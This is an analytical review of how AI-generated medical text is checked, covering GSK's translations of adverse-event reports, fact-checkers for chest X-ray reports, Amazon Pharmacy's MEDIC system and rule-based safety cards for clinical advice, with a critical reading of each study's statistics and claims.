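Rejecting a genuine report is the more serious mistake, because drug-safety teams are looking for reactions they haven't seen before. The averaging gives some protection, since one unfamiliar reaction in a routine 500-token report will hardly move the embedding. But a report in an unusual form, such as a long letter from a patient, is more likely to exceed the threshold. Sending distant documents to a person is much safer than discarding them, because a wrongly discarded report never reaches the translation stage and no later check can recover it.

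### Matching names against dictionaries

The second check is a fixed rule, the only strict one of the three. It searches the Japanese source and the English output for drug names listed in GSK's own dictionary and adverse events listed in MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary with about 28,000 preferred terms. The drug dictionary links brand names to generic names, so a translation can use either. If a drug or event appears in only one of the two texts, the rule flags the report, which then leaves the normal process to be corrected.

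A few invented examples show what the rule can and can't detect.

| Drugs in the source | Drugs in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Flag |
| A | A and B | Flag |
| A | A, misspelled every time | Flag, because A has no match |
| A | A, spelled correctly once and misspelled once | Pass |
| A | A and a made-up name in no dictionary | Pass |
| A suspected, B harmless | B suspected, A harmless | Pass |

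Hakim and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the fourth row, where the program doesn't recognise the misspelled name and the correct one satisfies the rule. The last two rows result from the same design. "Invented" has a narrow meaning here, because the rule detects an added drug only if its name is in the dictionary. The rule also doesn't use the rest of the sentence, so it can't identify which drug the reporter suspected. Pharmacy systems use similar fixed rules to check dosing directions.

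The researchers ran the check on 20 randomly chosen reports from the 210. It flagged every drug name that the experts had marked as invented. It missed some misspellings, all in reports that also contained the correct spelling.

Matching adverse events worked much less well. The researchers expected almost no mismatches between the Japanese reports and the contractor's translations, but many reports had a high share of unmatched events. They suggest this is because adverse events are often described in ordinary words, which are harder to match than drug names. A patient might "feel sick", "have nausea" or "be nauseous", and a dictionary may contain only one of these. Some mismatches may have been the contractor's mistakes, so the preprint doesn't establish a false-alarm rate.

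This weakness matters because adverse events were the most common source of error. At least 22 of the 210 reports had an event error but no drug error, so even a perfect check on drug names would have missed them. The preprint's abstract refers to "eliminating the occurrence of key errors", but the 20-report test supports that claim for only one kind of error.

### What zero misses can establish

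A perfect score on a small test is compatible with a fairly high miss rate. If a check misses a share m of errors, its chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% upper confidence bound:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Errors tested, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
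|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The sample size that matters in GSK's test is the number of invented names, not the 20 reports, and the preprint's text doesn't give it. If the sample resembled the full set, about 12 of the 20 reports had some kind of drug error, and only some of those errors were invented names. Even if all 12 had one invented name each, the check could still miss up to 22% of invented names, so the test doesn't show that it never misses one.

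The bound also accounts only for chance. Hakim and colleagues ran a pilot on 20 translations before the main review, and the expert found no wrong dates or times. The formula gives an upper bound of 14% for the share of translations with such errors, yet the main review found them in 64%. The share with wrong drug names or information rose from 10% to 60%. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The pilot may have had easier reports or a more lenient reviewer, and a confidence bound doesn't account for either.

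The rule's design is better evidence than the 20 reports because it guarantees that the rule will flag a false drug name if the name is in the dictionary, the program recognises it and the source contains no match. Those conditions may not always hold. For example, the dictionary may lack last month's new brand name, or the program may not recognise every Japanese spelling.

GSK could test these conditions with little manual work. A program could take several thousand correct translations, replace one drug name in each with another, and count how many the check flags. If the check caught all of 2,995 independent replacements, the upper bound on its miss rate for that kind of error would fall to 0.1%. Running the check on the original translations would give its false-alarm rate. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so experts would still need to examine some real outputs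 that passed.

### Entropy as a warning

The third check tries to find errors of any kind by measuring how uncertain the language model was about each token. It uses entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. In an invented example, the model must complete "The outcome was …" and has only three options.

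| recovered | unknown | fatal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 bits |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.56 bits |

The check would flag the second line but not the first. However, its formula includes no information about the patient. If the patient died, the answer in the first line is wrong, but the model's near-certainty still counts in that answer's favor.

GSK's display highlights the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy in each report, using stronger colour for the top 5% and top 1%. Because the cut-offs are relative to the report, a perfect translation has the same share of its tokens highlighted as a terrible one. The colours can help a reviewer decide where to look first within a report, but not whether the report needs checking.

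For whole reports, the researchers averaged the entropy of all the tokens and compared the averages with the experts' judgements. Clinically accurate reports had higher entropy than inaccurate ones (p = 0.0031 after correction for nine comparisons), which is the reverse of the pattern the check relies on. Two other comparisons were also significant, in the same direction. One was between reports with a mixed verdict on accuracy and inaccurate reports, and the other was between reports with a mixed verdict on drug errors and those with none. None of the comparisons for adverse events was significant.

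The language model tended to be more confident in its words in the reports it got wrong. Hakim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that the model's confidence is inappropriate when it is likely to fail. They still consider entropy a useful, if subtle, signal and recommend highlighting high-entropy text for review.

A more ordinary explanation may be that average entropy partly measures how detailed a report is. Reviewers often found repeated information in the outputs, and repeated text is very predictable, so it lowers the average entropy while making the report worse. Stock phrases do the same when they replace specific details. A good translation has more unusual names, dates and symptoms, which are harder to predict. Entropy also rises when there are several acceptable wordings, since "recovered" and "resolved" may both be correct. Comparing entropy only at drug names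 or dates would help to separate these explanations.

The average can also hide the errors that matter most. If one drug name in a 300-token report has three bits more entropy than usual, the average rises by only 0.01 bits. The reversed result therefore doesn't prove that highlighting individual words is useless. The preprint's only evidence on this is one highlighted report, which the researchers compared with an expert's list of errors.

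### What this does to confidence-based flags

Many systems send their least confident outputs to a person and accept the rest, which makes sense only if errors are more common among the uncertain outputs. Suppose 65 of 100 translations are inaccurate and staff have time to review 50. A random selection would include about 32 of the inaccurate translations. But if 40 of the 65 are in the more confident half, reviewing the less confident half would find only 25, fewer than choosing at random.

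In the kidney study, Qwen's stated confidence was nearly useless because it hardly varied. GSK's check used the model's token probabilities, which the model can't adjust to sound more certain, but they were still misleading. Both results show that a team has to test a confidence score on labelled cases before using it to decide what people review, though they don't show that confidence always fails.

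A score that is reliably backwards is as informative as one that points the right way, so GSK could in principle flag reports with unusually low entropy. But the preprint gives p-values rather than an AUROC or catch rate, so it isn't clear how many errors this would find. The direction might also change with a new language model. A calibrator like the one in the kidney study, or a classifier that uses the model's internal states, could learn the direction from labelled reports, but either would need retesting after each change of model.

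Another limitation of the distance and entropy scores is that both come from the translation model itself, one from its encoder and the other from its output probabilities. If the model processes a Japanese phrase incorrectly, the same error may affect its scores. Only the dictionaries are independent of the model, and they cover only names and terms. Hakim and colleagues didn't measure how many of the 137 reports not judged clinically accurate would have been flagged by the three checks together.

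### Later work at GSK and elsewhere

In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at GSK also tested whether a commercial language model could find safety information in 89 publications that a specialist had already assessed. The model identified all 25 abstracts with adverse events, all seven articles with pregnancy information and all 29 with possible safety signals, without false positives. It summarised all the abstracts correctly, but only 84 of the 89 full articles, because it had trouble with complicated tables.

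These results are much better than mt5-xl's, although finding an adverse event is easier than translating a whole report. As with the dictionary test, the true miss rate is statistically uncertain and could plausibly be as high as 11% for adverse events and 35% for pregnancy information. Glaser and colleagues estimate that the model reduced processing time by about 97%, from 890 minutes to 30, not counting the time people would need to check its answers. They hope such tools will eventually end the need for people to review every publication.

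*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from CIOMS, an international council that issues drug-safety guidance, describes a translation assistant in routine use. An unnamed drug company and its contractor launched it in 2021 for Portuguese, where it cut translation work by about 30%, and it now also covers Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. A human translator still checks every output, although fewer than 10% need correction.

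The team is considering checking only a sample. If nearly 10% of translations needed correction and translators read one in ten, about nine in every 100 translations would go forward with an uncorrected problem. Running a drug-name check on every report would add little work, but translators would still need to check dates, outcomes and the order of events.

Most of the wider evidence still comes from tests like GSK's. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and found that most used past data, standard benchmarks or early prototypes. They conclude that the evidence supports using language models for supervised tasks such as extraction and sorting, but not for making drug-safety decisions alone.

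Regulators have so far published general principles for AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration issued ten in January 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). These cover safety monitoring as well as drug development, according to TMF's *EMA and FDA set common principles for AI in medicine development* (2026). Notes from a meeting between EMA and industry groups list more specific guidance for pharmacovigilance as ongoing work.

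## Chest X-ray reports: a classifier compares the text with the image

GSK's checks compared one text with another or used the translation model's own scores. A chest X-ray report describes an image that the hospital still has, so a check can compare the report with the image itself.

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can draft a report from an X-ray. These drafts are most useful in an emergency department with no radiologist available, but an invented abnormality may also go unnoticed there. In *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*, Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023) proposed what they describe as the first check of such drafts against the image, using a support vector machine.

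### Turning a true sentence into a false one

A classifier needs examples of false sentences as well as true ones. Mahmood and colleagues made the false ones from 2,557 radiologists' reports collected at Indiana University. A program produced three altered versions of each report. It added a sentence about a finding the report didn't mention in the first, replaced a sentence with one about a different finding in the second, and reversed a finding in the third.

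Suppose a radiologist wrote "There is no pneumothorax", meaning no air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. The program swaps this for "There is pneumothorax" and then does the following:

1. It pairs the X-ray with the original sentence, labelled real, and with the altered sentence, labelled fake.
2. CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings, turns the X-ray into 512 numbers and each sentence into another 512.
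3. The program joins the two lists into 1,024 features.
4. The support vector machine learns a boundary between the real and fake pairs.

To check a generated report, the program runs each sentence through the same steps and deletes those that the classifier labels fake.

The classifier labelled 84.2% of the test sentences correctly, with an AUROC of 0.87. Labelling every sentence true would have been correct for 72%. The published averages imply that the classifier caught about 61% of the false sentences and flagged about 7% of the true ones, so roughly 77% of the sentences it flagged were false.

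The classifier did worse on reports that a program had actually generated. Mahmood and colleagues compared 198 of these with radiologists' reports on the same X-rays, using sentence embeddings to measure similarity. Deleting the flagged sentences brought 60 reports closer to the radiologist's version, left 55 unchanged and moved 83 further away. The paper reports a 16.1% improvement in quality because its formula, (60 + 55 − 83)/198, counts unchanged reports as successes. If they are not counted as successes, the result is −12%. Embedding similarity is a crude measure of accuracy, but these figures are no evidence that the deletions helped.

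### What a linear score leaves out

The support vector machine was linear, so its score is a sum:

score = (image weights × image numbers) + (sentence weights × sentence numbers) + constant

The image part is the same for every sentence about a given X-ray. So if the classifier rates "There is pneumothorax" as more suspicious than "There is no pneumothorax" for a healthy patient, it does the same for a patient with a collapsed lung. It can learn which sentences are usually false and which X-rays tend to come with false sentences, but not whether a particular sentence matches a particular X-ray.

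Mahmood and colleagues don't discuss this limit. They also tried neural networks, which can combine the two inputs, and found similar accuracy. That suggests much of the 84% came from clues in the sentences alone. For example, the program chose the added findings at random, so rare findings were probably more common in the false sentences than in the true ones.

The researchers later identified a different weakness, that the classifier depended on the writing style of its training reports. *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) adds that radiologists often put several findings in one sentence, and if one is wrong, the classifier can only keep or delete the whole sentence.

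### Checking findings and their locations

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes the final form of the successor, which checks findings instead of sentences. One program reduces each sentence to entries in a standard vocabulary, which record the finding's name, its location and whether it is present or absent. For example, "pulmonary vasculature engorged" becomes "vascular congestion", so differences in wording matter much less. This step is about 97% accurate. Another program locates 36 regions of the chest on the X-ray and gives each finding a rectangle.

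The false examples again come from altering true ones. If an X-ray shows edema (fluid in the lungs), the program changes the finding to "no edema", moves it to a place where edema appears in other patients, or replaces it with another finding, such as a lung cyst. This produced more than 27 million false examples.

The researchers then trained a neural network with two connected parts. An encoder learns to place each X-ray's embedding close to the embeddings of its true findings and far from those of false ones. A smaller network takes the embeddings of the X-ray and one finding, and outputs four numbers that define the rectangle and one that indicates whether the finding is true. Unlike the linear classifier, it can learn that the same finding is true of one X-ray and false of another.

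As the paper describes the setup, the network cannot learn to tell a true finding from its relocated copy. It receives the X-ray and the finding's name but not the claimed location, so the two are identical inputs with opposite labels.

The new network was more accurate than the old classifier on all four test datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of labelling every finding false, calculated from the published numbers of true and false examples in the full datasets. It assumes the test sets have the same mix.

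| Dataset | New network | 2023 classifier | Every finding labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome (gold) | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| MS-CXR | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 83% | 73% |

On MS-CXR, the network may be only two points better than a rule that ignores the X-ray. The paper doesn't give catch rates or false-alarm rates, and accuracy is a poor guide to them when so few of the findings are true. If all the network's mistakes on MS-CXR were false alarms, it would have flagged about 70% of the true findings.

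The checker also stopped being a classical statistical model as it improved. In 2023, the researchers left the encoder fixed and trained only the support vector machine, which has 1,024 weights and a constant. In 2025, they trained an encoder with 151 million parameters and a second network with 657,413. People can't inspect those weights the way they can inspect a logistic regression's.

The larger checker may also have more in common with the models it checks. The paper cites the same source for the encoder the checker started from and for CheXRepair, one of the seven report generators tested. The checker gave CheXRepair the worst scores of the seven, so this connection didn't hide the generator's overall weakness, but it could still cause both models to misinterpret the same X-rays.

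### What the concordance of 0.997 measures

The abstract reports a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.997 between the network's error estimates and estimates based on the true findings. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of numbers are identical, and lower when they differ in level or don't rise and fall together. A value of 0.997 seems to imply that the network misses almost nothing.

The numbers being compared are error scores, which combine the share of findings that are true with how well their locations overlap:

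error score = 1 − (share of findings judged true + average location overlap)/2

Mahmood and colleagues calculated this score twice, once from the network's judgements and once from the true findings. They then averaged each version over all the X-rays for each combination of report generator and dataset, which gave 28 pairs of averages from seven generators and four datasets. For XrayGPT on Chest ImaGenome, the averages were 0.622 and 0.626. Recalculating the concordance from the 28 pairs gives 0.997, so the headline figure compares averages, not individual findings.

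A checker can estimate the overall error rate correctly even if it flags the wrong findings. Suppose a generator reports 100 findings, of which 30 are false. Each checker in this table correctly estimates the error rate as 30%.

| False findings caught (of 30) | True findings flagged (of 70) | Estimated error rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 15 | 15 | 30% | 50% |
| 0 | 30 | 30% | 0% |

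The estimate is right whenever the number of false alarms equals the number of missed errors. The network's accuracy on altered findings makes the bottom row unlikely, but the concordance doesn't rule it out. A hospital could use the averages to choose between generators or to notice that one is getting worse, but a doctor with a single report can't use them to identify which finding is wrong.

Judging individual cases is much harder. *RadRef* (2026) evaluates another automatic measure that needs no reference report. Two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in 200 reports, one generated and one written by a radiologist for each of 100 X-ray studies. The measure ranked the two reports in the same order as the radiologists on 63% of the studies, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

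### Omissions and planted errors

The 2025 network doesn't check for omitted findings, which the paper leaves to future work. The comparison with the true findings also misses omissions. Mahmood and colleagues say in the 2024 version that they counted only true findings that matched something in the generated report. A report that describes the heart correctly but never mentions a collapsed lung could therefore get a perfect score.

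Automatic correction can also turn a detected error into a vaguer one. In the 2024 version, a program deletes the words for each flagged finding and Llama 3.2 repairs the sentence. One generated sentence said the X-ray showed none of four problems, and the checker flagged "no pneumothorax" as false. Llama's version ruled out the other three "or other significant abnormalities". If the patient did have a pneumothorax, the corrected report would still rule it out, but without naming it, so a doctor would find the mistake harder to notice. The 2024 paper nevertheless reports that correction increased the reports' similarity to radiologists' reports by about 40% on average.

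Planted errors may differ from real ones in how easy they are to detect and how much they matter. A vision-language model probably invents plausible findings, such as fluid where the image is blurred, more often than random ones, such as a lung cyst. *CorBenchX* (2025) criticises planting three errors in every report, because real errors don't follow that pattern, and notes that the planted errors left out confusion between left and right. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists examined reports with planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant. They judged that 71% of the invented findings they marked were insignificant.

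A checker can also learn how the errors were planted and ignore the patient's report. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) tested models that check a statement against both the patient's report and a cited reference text. A simple word-frequency model that never received the patient's report had an AUROC of 0.966 on the constructed examples, higher than that of any general language model they tested.

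### Checks with and without the image

A text-only check can find contradictions in a report, but an invented finding may not contradict anything else in it. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to test whether a report's diagnoses follow from its findings. If the vision-language model invents fluid around the lung and then diagnoses pleural effusion, the medical term for such fluid, the diagnosis follows from the finding even though the report is wrong.

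Text-only checks perform well on some errors. *RadCLARE* describes a language model trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. In 1,000 reports, it caught 437 of 506 expert-labelled errors (86%), and 88% of its flags were correct. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found that, without special training, GPT-4.1 caught 66.5% of planted errors and Llama 3.3 caught 54.0%. They tested no correct reports, so the false-alarm rates are unknown. Newer models have since overtaken both and would probably do better, but they still couldn't find an error that shows only when the text is compared with the image.

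Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, combine the two kinds of model in the opposite way from the 2023 system. An image classifier scores nine findings on the X-ray, and a small language model compares the scores with the report, interpreting phrases such as "no evidence of" and "possible". Their system flags a finding when its score is high but the report denies it or never mentions it, so the check covers omissions.

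Their test prevents a checker from relying on one input. They take two reports, one with a finding and one without it, and two sets of image scores, one high for that finding and one low. Each report appears once with scores that match and once with scores that don't:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Report describes the finding | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Report doesn't describe it | Inconsistent | Consistent |

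A checker that uses only the report or only the scores gets two of these four right. A checker whose score just adds the two inputs together, like the 2023 classifier's, can get at most three right.

The language model flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent pairs and 0.6% of the consistent ones. Fixed rules using the same scores flagged 85.5% and 24.4%, respectively. Almost all of the language model's advantage came from interpreting the wording, since the rules did just as well when a high-scoring finding was ruled out in the report or missing from it. Before training on this task, the model flagged most pairs of both kinds and was right only 53% of the time.

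These rates measure how often the report agrees with the image classifier, not how often it matches the patient's condition. If the classifier misses a small pneumothorax, a report that also misses it passes. The reports and scores came from different patients, and a program supplied the labels. Cheng and colleagues say the next test should pair each X-ray with its own report and have radiologists judge the flags.

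### Results on generated reports

Results are weaker on reports that vision-language models actually wrote. Warr, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components*, trained a separate image classifier for each of five diseases and flagged a report when it disagreed with the classifier. For each disease, between 72% and 80% of the reports passed. The average F1 score for the diseases mentioned was 46.8 for all reports and 54.3 for those that passed. Requiring the classifier to be at least 80% confident raised the score to 58.4, but then only 30% to 65% of the reports passed.

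The design draws on N-version programming, and the paper multiplies the two models' error rates as if their errors were independent. But both models were poor at detecting consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material), and its F1 score rose only from 5.6 to 5.8. When the researchers used a single, less accurate classifier for all the diseases, the reports that passed had a lower average F1 score (42.3) than the unchecked reports.

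*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) reports catch rates, though its method doesn't use the image to check the report. The generator writes one main report and several others at a higher temperature, and GPT-4 counts how many of the others support each sentence in the main one. The method flags sentences with little support. It caught 28% of the false sentences from one generator, and 73% of its flags were correct. For another generator, it caught 24%, and 71% of its flags were correct. The catch rates were low partly because the researchers set a strict limit on false alarms. The method also misses mistakes that a generator repeats in every report.

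Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ReXTrust*, compared several methods on findings from one of those generators, MedVersa.

| Check | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | The generator's internal activity | 0.875 |
| RadFlag | Repeated reports from the generator | 0.800 |
| Entropy | The generator's token probabilities | 0.736 |
| UniHD | Separate tools that gather evidence from the image | 0.657 |

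Of these four checks, the one that used independent evidence from the image did worst. UniHD wasn't designed for medicine, and Hardy and colleagues had to adapt it, so the result is better evidence about those tools than about using the image. But it does show that access to the original evidence isn't enough if the checker interprets it poorly. Entropy was moderately useful here, although its relationship with errors had been the reverse of what was expected for GSK's translations. One difference is that Hardy and colleagues scored individual findings, while GSK averaged over whole reports.

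ReXTrust itself is a trained classifier, but it learned from one generator's mistakes and needs access to that generator's internals.

The check with the highest catch rate uses the radiologist's report instead of the image. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it accepted 90% of correct test statements. Models trained on examples that contradicted the patient's report then rejected 76% of contradicted AI-written statements on average, compared with 17% for models trained without such examples. The AI-written statements came from six generators and from ReXErr, a collection of planted errors, and the 76% appears to be for ReXErr. The method can't check a first draft because the radiologist's report it needs doesn't exist yet.

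The labels in these studies are also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues and Hardy and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to decide whether each statement matched the radiologist's report, and in Zhang and colleagues' study its decisions agreed with clinicians' 84% of the time. Two radiologists checked a sample of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' labels and agreed with them closely. But when a label is based on a radiologist's report, a checker that correctly contradicts the radiologist is counted as wrong. In *ModaLens* (2026), adding the image lowered a model's balanced accuracy from 0.770 to 0.717, but the paper cautions that the drop doesn't show that the image misled the model, because the labels came from the reports.

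Critical errors are rare in some systems' reports, which lowers flag precision, the share of flagged reports that contain such errors. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found no critical errors in 95.3% of its generated reports, compared with 97.0% of radiologists' reports. Suppose a check caught 76% of the reports with critical errors and flagged 10% of the others. In 1,000 generated reports, it would catch 36 of the 47 with critical errors and flag 95 without any, so flag precision would be 27%. If the check instead flagged 10% of correct findings, a report with ten correct findings would have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the false alarms were independent.

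## Pharmacy directions and clinical advice: checks made of fixed rules

Fixed rules are a realistic alternative to a learned check for the directions on a medicine label, because the directions have only a few parts and, for many drugs, people can write down what some of those parts must be. This would be harder for chest X-ray reports, which can be wrong in more ways than anyone could list in advance. Amazon Pharmacy tested a set of fixed rules for medicine directions in its daily work.

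*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MEDIC (medication direction copilot). Prescribers often send directions in shorthand. A pharmacy technician retypes them in plain words, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds a mistake and sends the direction back, the pharmacy records a near miss. Small mistakes can be dangerous. For example, a patient who takes methotrexate daily instead of weekly may die.

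### One direction, step by step

MEDIC suggests a direction for the technician to use. A prescriber might send "apply 1 tab po daily" for a tablet, where "po" means by mouth.

1. Hundreds of pharmacy rules expand the shorthand to "apply 1 tablet by mouth daily".
2. DistilBERT, a small language model that here labels words instead of writing text, marks "apply" as the verb, "1 tablet" as the dose, "by mouth" as the route and "daily" as the frequency. Its training teaches it to copy what the prescriber wrote, mistakes included.
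3. The program compares these parts with a drug catalogue. The catalogue gives "take" as the verb for this tablet, so MEDIC stops, and the technician writes the direction without a suggestion.

If the prescriber had left out the verb, the program would have filled it in from the catalogue and suggested "take 1 tablet by mouth daily".

Four other rules stop a suggestion when the extractor finds two values for the same part of a direction, a dose without a verb, no frequency, or no dose for a tablet or capsule. These rules mostly check whether a part is present. The catalogue has set values for only some parts of each direction, so if the extractor changed "weekly" to "daily", the suggestion would go ahead unless the catalogue listed a frequency for that drug.

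The extractor seems very accurate, with six mistakes in 160,484 labelled parts. But the researchers built the test directions from the same patterns and word lists as the 10,000 artificial training directions, so real prescriptions are probably harder.

MEDIC also compares the technician's typed direction with the prescriber's and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past near misses, though it did less well on wrong verbs and dose forms because the catalogue had gaps. All 795 contained errors, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. Pais and colleagues say the live results differed from the 95.1% but do not give a live figure. The same extractor processes both texts, so if it misreads the prescriber's frequency and the technician accepts the resulting suggestion, the two readings will match and MEDIC will not flag the error.

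### Comparison with models that write the whole direction

Reviewers examined suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss. T5, an older open language model trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and corrected directions, produced 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31). Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023, produced 4.38 times as many as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64), even with ten examples in its prompt. Amazon kept the actual error rates confidential.

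The rules stopped MEDIC on about 20% of the prescriptions. Amazon rounded this figure to the nearest multiple of 20, so the true share could be from 10% to 30%. On the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's whole advantage over T5 therefore came from the rules stopping it on the hard cases, where T5 remained misleadingly confident. A stopped suggestion also counts as error-free, although a technician then has to write the direction and may get it wrong.

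These ratios show how well MEDIC's rules would have worked as a check on T5. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made about 151, with 58 on prescriptions MEDIC answered and 93 on those it declined. Withholding T5's suggestions whenever MEDIC declined would have caught about 62% of T5's errors and left 58, fewer than MEDIC's 100. Pais and colleagues don't report testing this combination, and the wide intervals make the exact gain uncertain.

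The comparison with Claude is less fair because MEDIC could use the drug catalogue, while Claude was given only the prescriber's direction and told that no more information was available. Some of Claude's mistakes were serious, including an extra dose of insulin at bedtime. In a small set of made-up examples, adding catalogue information to the prompt improved the output of Claude, ChatGPT4 and Gemini Pro, but the models still had difficulty with the hardest examples.

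### The live trial

Amazon Pharmacy then replaced its existing system with MEDIC and compared results before and after. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The paper doesn't give the length of the trial or the number of prescriptions.

The trial can't show how much the rules contributed, because the old system also combined rules with machine learning. Other changes at the pharmacy could also have affected the before-and-after comparison. Near misses are counted only when a pharmacist notices the error, so the number would also fall if pharmacists checked less carefully. The paper doesn't report errors that reached patients.

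Adoption of suggestions by technicians rose by 28.5% over the old system, and technicians edited 44.3% fewer of the suggestions they adopted. MEDIC also offered suggestions for 18.3% more prescriptions, despite the stops. For pharmacists, the paper reports only how many directions they sent back and has no comparable measure of what they thought of the system.

MEDIC is now mainly of historical interest because the models it beat are several generations old. Its trial measured near misses, but later accounts describe the result in stronger terms. Chen and Pais, in *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*, a July 2025 talk, call it a 33% reduction in direction errors. AWS's post *Advanced fine-tuning techniques for multi-agent orchestration* first calls it a reduction in "dangerous medication errors" and refers to near misses only later. The post also describes plans to make such tools part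 of a larger system of AI agents.

According to Chain Store Age, CVS Health also uses open language models to interpret prescribers' directions and reports faster dispensing, but that doesn't show whether the models interpret the directions correctly.

### Fifteen rules for clinical advice

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, applied fixed rules to a much broader task, clinical advice. Each answer from the language model must come with a "safety card", a structured form that records the type of action, the model's confidence, any missing information and the identifier of the patient whose records it used. Fifteen rules in five groups check the answer and the card:

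- **Format:** the card must be complete and readable by a program.
- **Authority:** patients must not receive a diagnosis or treatment recommendation directly, and advice to seek care must contain one of 14 set phrases.
- **Completeness:** the model must not recommend treatment if the card lists missing information.
- **Tools:** the patient identifier must match the current patient.
- **Consistency:** removing facts from a case must not make the answer more specific.

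The program immediately blocks any answer with a wrong patient identifier. For most other rule violations, it sends the language model instructions on what to fix and allows two attempts before referring the case to a clinician.

Some rules depend on what the language model enters on the card. If the model recommends a drug but doesn't record on the card that a kidney test is missing, the completeness rule can't detect the missing test.

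Wu and colleagues tested five language models with and without a handoff to a clinician. With the handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaces any answer that fails. Without it, the user gets the failed answer. The table gives the results for 200 artificial cases, with repair switched on. A breach is an answer that breaks at least one rule.

| Language model | Breaches with no checks | Answers allowed (with handoff) | Breaches reaching users, with handoff | Breaches reaching users, no handoff | Repairs that worked |
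|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 79.5% | 5 of 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 65.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 21 of 22 |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 88.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 21 of 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21 of 22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 21 of 24 |

The low breach figures with a handoff are close to guaranteed, because the rules that define a breach are also used to remove it. The meaningful difference between the models is how many of their answers pass the rules. A hospital using Qwen would have to send nearly four in five cases to its clinicians.

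### Why the same rules left different risks

Without a handoff, the remaining risk is roughly the share of answers blocked immediately plus the share whose repair failed. For Qwen, these shares were 30% and 48.5%. Qwen often produced a card the program couldn't read, and the repair step needs a readable card. A more structured repair prompt raised the share of allowed answers to 51.5% and lowered the breaches without a handoff to 49.5%.

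Nearly all of Llama's repairs worked, but the system blocked 34.5% of its answers without trying to repair them. Only the patient-identifier rule triggers an immediate block, so these answers probably used the wrong patient's records. Sonnet broke few rules and filled in its cards properly, which left little to repair.

Wu and colleagues write that the models' ranking by repair success matched their ranking by risk without a handoff. Llama's results contradict this, since it tied with Sonnet for the best repair rate but had the second-highest risk. The type of rule a model breaks also matters.

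Some of the differences between the table's columns may not come from the rules. If the system only blocks answers and makes no repairs, removing the handoff should leave every answer unchanged, so the breach rate should equal the rate with no checks. But it was 82.0% instead of 65.0% for Qwen, and 45.5% instead of 62.5% for Llama. The paper doesn't explain this.

Breach rates are also a poor measure of medical quality. Without checks, extra training on 1,920 safety examples raised Llama's breach rate on one benchmark from 12.7% to 51.0%, mainly because it damaged the format of the cards. Including 400 formatting examples in the training brought the rate down to 4.7%. With the rules and a handoff in place, at most 1.7% of the answers that reached users were breaches at any stage.

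### What a doctor found in the allowed answers

Wu and colleagues also tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios based on patients at three hospitals. The rules allowed 98.0% of its answers, and no breaches reached users when the handoff was on.

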